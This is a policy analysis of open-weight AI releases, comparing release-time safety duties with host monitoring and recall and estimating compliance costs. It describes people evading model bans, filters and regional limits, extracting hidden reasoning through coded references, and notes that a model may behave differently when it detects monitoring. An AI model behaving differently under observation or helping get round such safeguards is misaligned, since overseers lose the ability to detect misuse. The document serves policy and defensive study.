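A developer can give defenders access without publishing the weights. Meta says it will consider reserving access for groups such as major software providers and widely used open-source projects when a model's hacking ability reaches the company's threshold. This would preserve much of the benefit, since those groups maintain software that others rely on. It would do less for a hospital that can't send confidential records to an outside server, or for a small security team that the developer overlooks.

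Thresholds are also imprecise. No one has shown that serious harm begins at 75 percent on a set of hacking challenges or halfway to expert ability, and no one has justified the 5-point margin in the example either. A lower threshold blocks more models whose danger is doubtful, so more of the blocked models will turn out to have been harmless. Raman and colleagues would accept this and err on the side of safety. Their position has some merit because a developer can publish a wrongly withheld model later but can't withdraw a wrongly published one. But models become outdated quickly, and one published a year late may be of little use.

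A lower threshold for published weights also gives hosts exclusive control over some abilities. If the limit is 50 for a hosted model and 40 for an open-weight one, only hosts can offer models that score between 40 and 50. In an August 2026 essay reported by Fortune (2026), Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI. Zuckerberg had a commercial interest in this argument, but the concern doesn't depend on it. Kapoor and colleagues point out that only the developer of a closed model decides what behaviour is acceptable, whereas people who hold the weights can make different choices. Özcan and colleagues recognise that strict tiers could leave most of the world without access to some models, but think such tiers may still be the safest course.

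How much lower the threshold should be depends on the field, so the reduction should not be uniform for all open-weight models. The case for a lower threshold is strongest for biological weapons. Raman and colleagues suggest drawing a firm line earlier for such weapons than for hacking, because physical defences often take more time and money than software updates. The case is weaker for hacking if defenders can use the same model to repair flaws quickly, and weakest for any ability that people can already get by downloading a comparable model.

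## Do release-time duties give as much assurance as monitoring and recall?

Release-time duties currently give less assurance than a developer's ability to monitor a hosted model and switch it off. The gap is smaller than it may appear, because hosts miss some misuse and banned users come back. The gap is largest when the pre-release tests were wrong, because a host can still act on what it learns later.

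The table compares the two approaches on the four functions of ongoing control and on learning from incidents, which depends on the other four.

| Function | What a host can do, and its limits | Release-time duty that helps most | What the duty leaves uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeing misuse | Logs show patterns across accounts, but some users hide behind stolen access or resellers | Adversarial fine-tuning test | Who misuses the model, how often, and harm that needs no dangerous ability |
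| Restricting users | Bans, filters and identity checks hinder people, but many return | Tamper resistance, mainly from filtered training data | Users who supply the missing knowledge themselves |
| Correcting faults | One repair reaches every user, once the host notices the fault | Staged release | Faults that people discover after the last stage |
| Withdrawing the model | The host can end the service, but not imitations trained on the model's outputs | Lower capability threshold | Dangerous models that the developer judged safe |
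| Learning from incidents | Past cases improve the host's filters, but companies share little | Staged release, until the weights come out | Misuse of downloaded copies that nobody reports |

### Seeing misuse

Public evidence shows that hosts catch some serious misuse, but not what share of it. Much of the detail comes from one company, Anthropic, describing cases it found, so it is weak evidence about other hosts.

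In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. They scored each account by the user's intent and skill, the model's contribution and the likely damage. The share they rated medium risk or higher rose from 33 percent in the first half of that period to 56 percent in the second, though better detection may explain part of the rise.

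The logs also showed that the strongest sign of a high-risk account was using the model to move between machines inside a network the attacker had already entered, which only 54 of the 832 accounts did. Technical skill and the number of attack techniques used were weak predictors of risk. Unless a host shares findings like these, a developer planning an adversarial fine-tuning test has to guess which behaviours matter most.

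Hosts sometimes catch an operation before it does much harm. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a network of about 70 fake news sites that the company traced to a French advertising agency. The network had published at least 8,913 articles, but most had attracted little attention from real readers when Anthropic closed the account.

Other operations lasted longer. One hacktivist targeted European political organisations for a month using stolen API keys, the credentials that let software use a model, and broke into at least 14 of 42 targets. The hacktivist's requests blended in with those of the keys' owners. Other attackers in the same report completed break-ins within two or three hours, so a host that bans an account the next day may be too late.

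Some misuse cannot be detected from any single conversation. A Chinese app studio used Claude, Anthropic's model, to play more than 4,700 invented people on dating apps. Over two weeks, these personas talked to at least 25,000 users, and each exchange looked like ordinary role-play. An adversarial fine-tuning test would not have prevented this, because the fraud required only the ability to hold a conversation.

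The US standards agency NIST found wider weaknesses in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), which drew on 87 papers and three workshops with more than 250 participants. Rao and colleagues report that organisations lack trusted standards for what to monitor and how, and that few track violations of their terms of service. Detailed logs can intrude on users' privacy, human reviewers can't keep up with large services, and a model may behave differently when it detects monitoring. The report collected experts' views and did not measure how often monitoring fails.

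An open-weight developer can still learn about misuse from some of the sources a host uses. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* lists outside partners and public information as sources, alongside the company's own detection tools. Anthropic learned of a Russian influence operation in the Central African Republic from a tip by investigators at INPACT and All Eyes on Wagner. An open-weight developer could receive the same tip, but it couldn't check usage logs or close the operation's account.

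Unlike monitoring, a pre-release test can find a dangerous ability before anyone has used it, so a host should test as well as monitor. An open-weight developer has to use the test in place of monitoring logs, and the test can't show how many people will misuse the model or what they will try.

### Restricting users

Bans are a weak barrier against organised groups. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to improve their own models. Anthropic later attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba alone. When Anthropic banned one group of nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic quickly moved to other accounts. These campaigns aimed to copy the model, but criminals also buy stolen access through resellers.

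In May 2026 an Anthropic filter blocked a request for help with a grant application to enhance a mosquito-borne virus. The company traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude in countries where Anthropic does not offer it. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator was back within days. The platform also sent more permissive models the questions that Claude would refuse. Anthropic does not assert that the scientists intended harm, but the case shows that restricting one model can move the work to another.

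Restrictions can still reduce the help a determined user gets. A bird flu researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, using a server in the United States to get around Anthropic's regional limits. Filters on the stronger models confined the work to two of the weakest models, and Anthropic judged the help from those two to be mainly clerical.

Among the release-time duties, filtering the training data comes closest to restricting users, and it works even against someone with a stolen key. But it can't make exceptions for vetted users, and it fails when a user pastes in the missing information. A host can also filter its training data and keep account controls as a second barrier.

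That second barrier matters most when the same request could serve medicine or a weapon. A reseller's customer used Anthropic's Opus 5 model to draft a complete grant application on how poxviruses evade the immune system, and Anthropic's filter did not stop it because the work had legitimate uses. The company concluded that filters can't reliably detect intent in such cases, and that it can safely offer its strongest biology abilities only to trusted users. An open-weight developer can't restrict access this way once it has published the weights.

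### Correcting faults

A host can repair a fault for everyone at once, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, but it has to notice the fault first. Participants in the NIST workshops said organisations need agreed levels of performance below which they must act. They also lacked good reference answers for judging a model's outputs, and some had no clear plan for responding to problems that monitoring revealed. A gradual decline could therefore last much longer than GPT-4o's obvious flattery, which lasted five days.

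Hosts can also respond to attacks that their testers did not foresee. Anthropic hides Claude's full reasoning from customers, partly to make the model harder to copy. Moonshot found that it could save a coded reference to that reasoning, start a new session and get Claude to turn the reference back into text. Anthropic says it is introducing new defences against this. An open-weight developer could add such a defence only to its next model.

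Staged release gives an open-weight developer the same chance for a limited time, which was about two weeks for GLM-5.3. It helps most with faults that many users encounter quickly, and much less with a weakness that takes a skilled attacker months to find.

### Withdrawing the model

A lower capability threshold can prevent harm that withdrawing a model would only cut short. If a developer correctly judges a model too dangerous to publish, nobody can misuse the weights. A host may discover the same danger only after several people have exploited it. But the threshold provides no further protection if the developer wrongly judges the model safe.

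Withdrawal also has limits. Anthropic found in its own research that a model trained on a leading model's answers can gain dangerous abilities in biology or hacking, even when few of the answers concern those subjects. The original's safeguards do not carry over. Switching off the original would not affect the imitation, and the imitation's developer might publish its weights. A host may also hesitate to withdraw a model because doing so cuts off every paying customer.

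### Learning from incidents

A host can use what it learns from one attack to prevent the next. Guru and colleagues describe how Anthropic updated its automatic detectors to look for the behaviour of the highest-risk accounts and began blocking some prohibited requests as they arrived. The company also shares findings with governments and other developers. In one 30-day search, it found about 35 research efforts linked to state institutions it considers adversarial. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some could also have had harmful uses.

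This learning often stays inside one company. Rao and colleagues found that public databases of AI incidents use different criteria, nobody runs a central reporting system, and companies have little incentive to report. Many incidents become public only through news coverage. Reports of individual incidents can also miss harm that is spread thinly across thousands of people.

Open weights help outside researchers learn about a model's faults, but not about what a criminal does with a private copy. A staged release is the only release-time duty that provides any evidence of misuse, and it does so only until the weights come out.

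### An illustration over 24 months

A simple calculation shows how much better pre-release testing would have to be to make up for losing recall. All the figures are invented. Suppose that tests sometimes pass a dangerous model, and that each such model does the same amount of harm every month if nobody intervenes. For a hosted model, the exposure, measured in months' worth of full harm, is:

exposure = d + (1 − w) × (T − d)

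Exposure to a dangerous hosted model, in months, is d + (1 − w)(T − d), where T is the period under consideration, d is the number of months before the host discovers the danger, and w is the share of later harm that withdrawal stops. Over 24 months, if the host discovers the danger after 2 months and withdrawal stops 90 percent of the later harm, the exposure is 2 + 0.1 × 22 = 4.2 months. For an open-weight model that nobody can recall, it is the full 24 months.

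Expected harm is proportional to the share of dangerous models that the tests miss, multiplied by the exposure. If the host's tests miss 10 percent and its exposure is 4.2, the result is 0.10 × 4.2 = 0.42. The open-weight developer's exposure is 24, so its tests can miss at most 0.42 ÷ 24, or 1.75 percent, to give the same result.

| Hosted model | Exposure of hosted model | Exposure of open-weight model | Share of dangerous models that open-weight tests may miss |
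|---|---|---|---|
| Danger found after 2 months; withdrawal stops 90% of later harm | 4.2 months | 24 months | 1.75% |
| Danger found after 2 months; withdrawal stops 50% | 13 months | 24 months | 5.4% |
| Danger found after 12 months; withdrawal stops 90% | 13.2 months | 24 months | 5.5% |

In the first row, the open-weight developer's tests can miss at most about a sixth as many dangerous models as the host's. In the other two rows, they can miss at most a little over half as many. Slow discovery weakens the host's advantage about as much as ineffective withdrawal does, so the comparison depends heavily on how well the host monitors its service.

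Proving that a test is this reliable would be harder still. To be 95 percent confident that a test misses no more than 10 percent of dangerous models, a regulator would have to try it on 29 models known to be dangerous, and the test would have to catch them all. To lower that limit to 1.75 percent, the regulator would need 170 such models. It is unlikely to have that many, let alone 170 that resemble the next release. A developer might therefore have a good enough test but be unable to give a regulator good reason to trust it.

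Current practice does not suggest that open-weight developers test more thoroughly to make up for the lack of monitoring and recall. Casper and colleagues examined the documentation for ten widely downloaded families of text models released in 2025. Six described some effort to make the training data safer. Apart from OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss, none reported testing altered versions, training models to resist tampering or releasing them in stages. Z.AI has since released GLM-5.3 in stages. Developers may have done more than they reported, but outsiders can't rely on safety work that developers haven't disclosed.

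The calculation leaves out several things that could change the answer:

- Harm is not constant. If one attack in the first month causes most of it, recall in the third month achieves little. If misuse grows as attackers develop better methods, early recall is worth more than the calculation suggests.
- An open-weight model may do more harm per month because users can remove its safeguards. If it did twice as much, its tests could miss only about 0.9 percent of dangerous models.
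- The host may never discover the danger, in which case its exposure is also 24 months.
- After a withdrawal, attackers may switch to another model, so total harm may fall by much less than 90 percent.
- Copies of an open-weight model can remain in use after 24 months, though a better model may make them obsolete sooner.
- The calculation ignores the benefits of both kinds of release, including attacks that defenders prevent with an open-weight model.

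### What still works after publication

A few measures can still reduce harm after publication, but most depend on people other than the developer. Download platforms such as Hugging Face have the most direct influence. They can remove a model, check the identity of people who want it and warn those who already have it.

Platforms first have to find the models they want to remove. Casper and colleagues report that platforms struggle to reliably identify models that break their rules, partly because there are so many models. Tse and colleagues add that the original developer's restrictions on use often disappear when someone uploads an altered version. Platforms have to do the work of searching for these versions, and a person they turn away can look for a copy elsewhere.

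Companies that run open-weight models for customers can also log requests and close accounts. This could restore much of the ongoing control over the largest models, because few people can run them at home. But a well-funded attacker can rent computers and run the model privately, so this control works best against people with less money and skill.

#### Identifying derived models

Model provenance means tracing where a model came from and how people have changed it. A platform that removes a dangerous model could use it to find the model's altered descendants. Developers can help by building a watermark, a hidden identifying signal, into the weights before release. Researchers can also compare two models' weights statistically to judge whether one descends from the other.

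Casper and colleagues describe serious obstacles to both watermarking and model comparison. Watermarks meant to identify a model's outputs can become undetectable after fine-tuning, merging or compression. Comparing two models takes little compute, but mapping all the relationships on a platform like Hugging Face would take millions of comparisons. Current methods also work poorly on models that have several parents or that learned only from another model's outputs. A false match could lead a platform to remove an innocent developer's work.

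Provenance methods can reveal which model someone altered, but they don't stop anyone from running the altered version. The UK AI Security Institute compares them to fingerprinting, which helps criminal investigations even though a careful offender can avoid leaving prints. It expects the main difficulty to be getting platforms to adopt the tools. Casper and colleagues found no reported use of provenance methods for any of the ten model families they examined.

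#### Updates that users choose to install

A developer can also publish a safer replacement and try to make the old model obsolete. This works best when the new version is more capable or cheaper to run, because users then have a reason to switch even if they don't care about the fault.

Tse and colleagues warn that a flaw can spread widely when many products depend on the same few open-weight models. Even if the original developer pays to repair a faulty model, each company that built on it has to decide whether to replace its copy, and may have to pay to repeat its own fine-tuning and testing.

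A law could make some of these companies responsible. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, consider three ways to deal with people who modify someone else's model:

- giving them legal duties, such as testing the modified model
- requiring the original developer to reduce the risk from modifications
- relying on guidance and existing liability law

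They expect duties on the original developer to be necessary, because modifiers are too numerous and varied for one set of rules to suit them all. They would also place targeted duties on modifiers who can still raise the risk to an unacceptable level, because the original developer can't foresee every modification. These duties could get responsible companies to install a repair, but an anonymous criminal would probably ignore them.

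#### Stronger outside defences

Defences such as screening DNA orders and patching software can work even when nobody knows which model an attacker used. DNA manufacturers, software companies, and the hospitals and banks that install the patches pay for these defences, sometimes with public money, although they had no part in the decision to publish the model.

Attackers can also use AI to weaken such defences. Anthropic describes a hacking group, which it links to Russian espionage, that used AI agents to check whether security products recognised its malicious software and, if so, to rewrite it until it escaped detection. A security company's update could then stop the attackers for much less time than before.

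These measures only partly make up for the monitoring and recall lost when a model's weights are published. In the first row of the illustration, suppose platforms discover the danger after 2 months and removing the model prevents 20 percent of later harm. The open-weight model's exposure then falls from 24 months to 2 + 0.8 × 22 = 19.6 months, and its tests can miss up to 2.1 percent of dangerous models instead of 1.75 percent. Platforms would have to prevent a much larger share of the harm to make recall unnecessary.

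If defences maintained by DNA manufacturers, software companies and hospitals halved the harm from hosted and open-weight models alike, the open-weight developer's tests would still have to meet the 1.75 percent limit to match the host. But harm from the open-weight model might fall below the level society accepts. Publishing the weights could then be acceptable even though the release-time duties had not replaced recall, provided these organisations kept up their defences for as long as people used the model.

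## Do heavy pre-release duties favour large developers?

Heavy pre-release duties favour large developers if they apply to everyone, because much of the cost is the same for a small model as for a large one. A law can avoid most of this advantage by exempting small companies or less capable models, as the American state laws already do. But nobody can recall an exempt developer's weights after release either, so exemptions can reduce assurance that released models are safe.

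### Who would pay

Large companies such as Meta, OpenAI and Alibaba publish weights but also run other businesses. They already employ safety researchers and lawyers, and income from those businesses can pay for a release that earns nothing directly.

Small developers and universities also train models from scratch, as the research group EleutherAI did for *Deep Ignorance*. A start-up may have only one product, and a university project may depend on a grant with a fixed end date. Even working out which rules apply takes time. The 2025 position paper *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms of Major AI Conferences* argues that the Act places a substantial documentation burden on ordinary researchers, who first have to assess whether their work triggers any duties.

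The third group, people and organisations that modify someone else's model, is by far the largest. It includes hospitals, software companies and hobbyists, and some of them spend only a few hundred dollars on computing. A testing duty that Meta can easily afford could cost them many times their whole budget.

### Fixed costs and costs that grow

Specialist testers cost about the same whether a model has 7 billion parameters or 700 billion. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes tests that compare how often novices succeed at simulating the main steps of a biological attack with and without the model's help. Laboratory space and supervision for such a study cost no less for a small model. The costs of secure computers for hazardous data and of lawyers are also largely fixed.

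Waiting is also a fixed cost, and it can be the largest. Suppose a start-up spends $1 million a month on staff and has no other product to sell. A three-month delay costs it $3 million, on top of the cost of testing. A large company may lose more revenue in total, but it can support itself with income from its other products.

Larger models cost more to test and retrain because each test question and each retraining step takes more computation. More capable models also need harder tests. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that clients asked the evaluation company EquiStamp for a harder hacking test built on serious, undisclosed software flaws. One such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and EquiStamp would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments.

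Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) gives prices for ordinary tests of AI agents. One research project spent about $40,000 to run nine models through nine sets of tasks. Repeating every test eight times, to get more reliable results, would have cost about $320,000. The article notes that a single run of one test can cost more than a graduate student's annual travel budget.

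Audits cost more because they require people's time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) gives estimates for several levels of audit, "with very high uncertainty". At the most basic level, the auditor relies heavily on what the company says. At the next level, the auditor gathers direct evidence over several months.

The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) has the best breakdown of fixed and growing costs. It estimated what a strict draft of the Act would cost developers of models trained with 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ calculations. Across that range, the investment needed to build a model rose about 33-fold, from €61 million to €2 billion, while compliance costs less than doubled.

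| Item | Published estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Nine sets of agent tests on nine models, run once | About $40,000 | Hugging Face |
| The same tests, run eight times | About $320,000 | Hugging Face |
| One unpublished software flaw for a hacking test | $50,000–100,000 | Axios |
| Basic audit | $300,000–600,000 | *Frontier AI Auditing* |
| Audit based mainly on direct evidence | $1 million or more | *Frontier AI Auditing* |
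| Audit with continuous access | Several million dollars a year | *Frontier AI Auditing* |
| Compliance with the 2023 draft, model of 10²⁴ calculations | About €820,000, or 1.34% of investment | The Future Society |
| Compliance with the 2023 draft, model of 10²⁶ calculations | About €1.4 million, or 0.07% of investment | The Future Society |

The Future Society, a non-profit, concluded that these costs were negligible and argued on that basis for stricter rules. *Red Teaming AI Policy*, a 2025 paper on how companies might avoid the Act, cites estimates that compliance could cost up to €400,000 and raise development costs by up to 17 percent. Both conclusions can be right, because they concern projects of different sizes. A bill of €400,000 is 17 percent of a project that costs about €2.4 million, but only 0.02 percent of one that costs €2 billion.

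None of these estimates covers an adversarial fine-tuning test. Testers would spend at least $1 million on computing, plus the cost of staff and data, to match the computing budget OpenAI assumed an attacker would have for gpt-oss.

### A $2 million duty

Suppose a law makes every developer spend $2 million before publishing a model's weights, whatever the model's size. Running the tests costs another 1 percent of the model's training budget. These figures and the budgets in the table are invented.

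| Developer | Training budget | Fixed cost as a share of budget | Total cost as a share of budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large company | $500 million | 0.4% | 1.4% |
| Small developer | $10 million | 20% | 21% |
| Company that fine-tunes an existing model | $50,000 | 4,000% | 4,001% |

Cheaper computing would hardly help the small developer, because nearly all of its compliance cost is the fixed $2 million. The large company can also spread part of that sum over several releases. If $1.2 million of it pays for a laboratory and permanent staff who can handle four releases a year, the fixed cost of each release falls to $1.1 million, or 0.22 percent of the company's training budget. A developer that releases one model a year pays the full $2 million.

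A 20 percent surcharge doesn't necessarily stop a small developer, which might raise more money or charge for support. But recovering the cost is harder with open weights than with a hosted service, because anyone can use the model without paying.

### What size thresholds exempt

The small developer in this example would pay almost none of these costs under current American state law. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes the size thresholds in California, New York and Illinois as materially identical. All three laws cover developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and a $10 million budget would pay for far less than that. The heaviest duties apply only if the developer and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Counting affiliates stops a large company from avoiding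 these duties by moving its AI work into a small subsidiary.

Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version that passed its first chamber, a developer below the revenue threshold has to publish a short report with basic facts such as the model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. Only developers above the threshold also need a safety framework, risk assessments and the annual audit.

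The computing threshold will cover more developers over time. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* says only a handful of models exceed 10²⁶ calculations today, but analysts project about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The revenue threshold would still spare small companies the heavier duties. It may not spare a large private university, whose revenue from tuition and hospitals can exceed $500 million even if its AI laboratory is small.

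Neither revenue nor computing power is a direct measure of how dangerous a model is. A start-up with wealthy investors and few sales could train a very capable model and publish the weights with only the short report. A capability threshold would track danger more closely, but the developer would have to test its model to learn whether it was exempt. A regulator could reduce the cost of testing by requiring a cheap screening test for every model and the full $2 million programme only for models that score highly on it. The screening test would miss some dangerous models, particularly if it did not include retraining.

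#### Relief in Europe

Amendments to the EU's AI Act took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Some concessions for small and medium-sized firms now also cover "small mid-caps", which ACT's *What European Startups and SMEs Should Know* (2026) describes as companies with fewer than 750 employees and €150 million in turnover. ACT, which lobbies for small technology companies, had asked for this change. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists simplified technical documentation among the concessions.

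This relief reduces paperwork, but not the cost of hiring a virologist or the time a retraining test takes. The Future Society estimated that documentation and quality management made up about 44 percent of the compliance cost for the smallest model it considered. Halving the cost of both would cut the total by about 22 percent, and by less under a law that also required adversarial fine-tuning tests.

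People who modify models get much broader relief. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model normally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less, and so does dangerous fine-tuning, since the longest attacks in *Deep Ignorance* took only 34 chip-hours. The guidelines protect small modifiers from costs they couldn't afford, but they also exempt most of the people who could make a published model more dangerous.

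The Illinois text is less clear about companies that modify existing models. It counts the computing used for the original training run together with any fine-tuning a developer applies to an earlier model. Read broadly, this could make a small company a "frontier developer" for fine-tuning a very large model. A narrower reading would count only the computing the company itself used. The revenue threshold would exempt the company from the audits in either case.

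### An advantage for followers

A rule based on marginal risk can favour smaller developers, because it requires least of those who are behind. The first developer to reach a new level of ability has no comparable model to cite, so it has to design new tests and justify the whole increase in risk. A follower can show that its model adds little to what people can already download, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. The EU code also helps followers by waiving outside evaluation for models no riskier than an earlier one.

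If the leader's tests cost $2 million and the follower's comparison costs $300,000, the follower saves 85 percent. Leaders are usually large companies, so this partly offsets their advantage in spreading fixed costs. But large companies can be followers too, and a small developer that makes a breakthrough would have to pay the full $2 million. Also, if the leader's tests missed a danger, every follower that relied on them would miss it too.

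### The July 2026 dispute

Who gains from stricter rules became a public dispute in July 2026, after Moonshot released Kimi K3 and US officials considered restricting Chinese open-weight models. Axios reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) that both companies were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. Critics, including the Trump administration adviser David Sacks, said the resulting scrutiny could amount to regulatory capture, in which rules meant to protect the public instead protect established companies.

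On 24 July a group of technology companies published the letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Its main economic argument is that open weights increase competition and so lower prices. The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", but ask policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" and to invest in shared datasets, tools and evaluation frameworks. They also want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". This last request is hard to reconcile with release-time duties, which apply before anyone has demonstrated harm.

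Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* reports that none of the letter's first signatories sold access to a closed frontier model. Google and OpenAI, both of which sell such access, signed over the following weekend. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reported that this left Anthropic as the only frontier lab to decline.

Amodei replied on 27 July with Anthropic's call for mandatory testing of all models except less capable ones. He agreed with the signatories that open weights widen access and give customers more control, but disputed their claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop or help defenders more than attackers.

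Techdirt (2026), a technology policy site, objected to the mandate. It accepted that safety testing is important, but warned that a legal requirement could become "an expensive compliance-function of box-checking that only the largest companies can do". It questioned why Amodei also wanted a crackdown on distillation, since a test would catch a dangerous ability however the model acquired it. Techdirt gave no cost figures and did not discuss the exemption for less capable models, which would remove much of the burden.

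Small companies lobbied mainly against a ban. HSToday's *Startup Founders Urge Trump Not to Shut Off Chinese Open Weight AI* reported that almost 200 companies had appealed to the administration through the new Little Tech Association. ChinaTechNews' *Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models* (2026) quoted the association's executive director, Harry Godfrey, as saying a ban would be "an existential threat to hundreds of companies". These companies mostly build on other developers' models. A testing duty on the original developer would cost them nothing directly, but they would lose access to any model that failed the tests or that its developer decided not to publish.

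The companies also differed in Massachusetts, where Anthropic endorsed a bill that required independent tests for catastrophic risk every six months, while OpenAI endorsed a rival version without that requirement. At the prices in *Frontier AI Auditing*, two basic audits a year would cost $600,000 to $1.2 million.

### Whether large developers would gain

Both sides had money at stake. Free models take customers from Anthropic and OpenAI, while Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models. The law firm Mishcon de Reya calls Anthropic's position defensible in principle in *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models*, but notes that it comes from a well-capitalised company. But motives don't show what a rule would do. A company can profit from a rule that also protects the public, and a small developer can sincerely oppose one that would hardly affect it.

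The evidence supports the claim that a uniform duty would weigh more heavily on small developers. In The Future Society's figures, the burden as a share of investment was about 19 times higher for the smallest model than for the largest. But even the smallest model required €61 million. If a law covers only developers who can raise that much, a duty costing $2 million would be a minor burden and probably wouldn't decide whether they can compete. The estimates come from calculations and interviews, so they don't show that any developer has abandoned a release because of such a duty.

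The claim that heavy pre-release duties favour large developers is weaker for the existing state laws, which exempt small companies from the expensive parts. It could become stronger if legislators adopted a capability threshold and left it unchanged for years. *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* (Cottier, 2025) estimates that the price of running a model at a given level of performance falls between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, while thorough evaluation of new abilities may cost millions of dollars a year. If training costs also fall quickly, developers with small budgets will reach today's threshold with models just as dangerous as those that were expensive to train, while the tests remain expensive.

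Heavier duties for open weights would also favour hosting over publishing, whatever the developer's size. A small company that couldn't afford an adversarial fine-tuning test might offer its model as a hosted service instead. It would stay in business, but its customers would lose private use and the freedom to modify the model. Large companies could keep publishing weights, so the main effect might be to leave open-weight development to companies such as Meta and OpenAI. Requiring tests of both open and closed models, as Amodei proposes, would reduce this effect but not remove it, because the open-weight developer would still need the more expensive test.

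A shortage of testers could hurt small developers even if they could pay for testing. Some testers told Axios that they now get days rather than weeks to study a model before release. Developers grant access voluntarily, so testers also have to stay on good terms with them. If a law made outside testing compulsory before more testers were trained, large companies could book the available testers months ahead, and a start-up with one model would have to wait.

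### Shared facilities and public funding

A shared test facility would let developers split the fixed costs of secure computers, hazardous test questions and specialist staff, which it could use for one model after another. Suppose the facility costs $10 million a year to run and a developer testing alone would spend $2 million per release (both figures are invented). With 20 releases a year, developers would pay $500,000 per release. With only five, they would pay $2 million, the same as testing alone.

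The main drawback for assurance is that every model gets the same tests, so if the facility overlooks one way of retraining a model, it does so for all 20. Developers may also learn what the tests contain and train their models to pass them. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends secure test environments where developers cannot observe or influence the tests. A facility could also use a different outside team for part of each evaluation, though this would reduce the savings.

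To assess hacking skills, a shared facility could buy an unpublished software flaw once and test several models with it, but the flaw would lose much of its value as a test if its details leaked. It would also endanger the software's users until someone fixed it. A responsible facility would therefore report it to the software company quickly, which would limit how many developers could share the cost.

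Developers could also share test results. Hugging Face complains in its article that companies, academics and auditors each pay to run the same tests on the same models, then publish only a final score. If they published full records in a common format, others could spend their money on new tests. But records of a successful attack on a dangerous model could help criminals, so the most sensitive records would have to stay with approved testers.

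Public funding would remove the cost to small developers. It could also improve assurance, because testers who don't depend on a developer for payment have less reason to please it. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that someone other than the audited company should pay at its higher levels of assurance. Governments could charge large companies the full price and subsidise smaller ones.

A fixed public budget would create pressure for cheaper tests, though. With 20 releases a year, audits at $1 million each would cost $20 million, and basic ones at $300,000 would cost $6 million. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, a basic audit can't detect abilities that take sophisticated work to bring out. An attacker who retrains published weights is doing that kind of work. A government that chose basic audits to save $14 million a year would have no assurance about the abilities such an attacker could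 bring out, which is the assurance open-weight models need most.

### Reusing results for modified models

Companies that modify models could rely on the original developer's tests and examine only what they changed. Hacker and Holweg propose this kind of joint testing in *The regulation of fine-tuning*. The original developer would test the base model in general use, and the modifier would test the new version in its intended setting. Duties would grow with the extent of the modification and the potential harm. Small firms could comply in simpler ways but would remain liable for damage.

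The savings could be large. If 100 companies each spent $2 million testing a version of the same model, the total would be $200 million. If the original developer spent $2 million testing the model and each company spent $20,000 testing its own changes, the total would be $4 million.

For open-weight models, an adversarial fine-tuning test makes this reuse of earlier test results easier to justify. If testers have retrained the model with a million-dollar budget and found no unacceptable danger, a company that adapts it to answer customer emails is unlikely to create one. The earlier result is less reassuring if a company trains the model on a large private library of virology papers, because the original testers may not have had such data. A test of the released version alone would justify much less reuse, because it would provide little evidence about modified versions.

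Reuse therefore gives less assurance when a modification goes beyond what the original testers tried. Computing power alone is a poor guide to when that happens. Hacker and Holweg would combine a computing threshold with a review of whether the change introduces or increases a risk. This would catch a small but dangerous modification if the modifier reviewed it honestly. It would also move most of the cost to the original developer, which is reasonable for Meta but hard on a university that publishes a base model for others to build on.

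### The proportionality test

A regulator also has to decide how much testing to require. The 2026 *Science* paper on proportionality, as RAND summarises it, applies three conditions from EU law. A measure must be suitable (it meets a minimum level of effectiveness for a legitimate aim), necessary (no less restrictive measure would work equally well) and balanced (its burden doesn't clearly outweigh its benefit). *Science Policy Forum Paper* (2026), from Irregular, a security firm whose chief executive is a co-author, lists computing, development effort and disruption to deployment among the burdens that count.

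The paper may influence how officials apply the AI Act, since nine of its authors work at the EU AI Office and two at the Commission's Joint Research Centre (European Commission, 2026). Its main example is tests of how well AI finds software flaws. The invented figures below show how the conditions might work for an open-weight model.

| Test | Cost | Share of dangerous models it catches |
|---|---|---|
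| Standard questions put to the released version | $20,000 | 40% |
| Retraining by one team, then testing | $300,000 | 80% |
| Outside review without retraining | $600,000 | 60% |
| Retraining by several teams over months | $5 million | 85% |

The outside review fails the second condition, because retraining by one team costs half as much and catches more. The standard questions are cheap but may not be suitable, since they measure refusals that users can remove. The choice between retraining by one team and the longer programme depends on the third condition. The longer programme costs another $4.7 million and reduces the share of dangerous models missed from 20 percent to 15. The extra cost may be reasonable if the danger is a biological weapon but excessive if it is spam.

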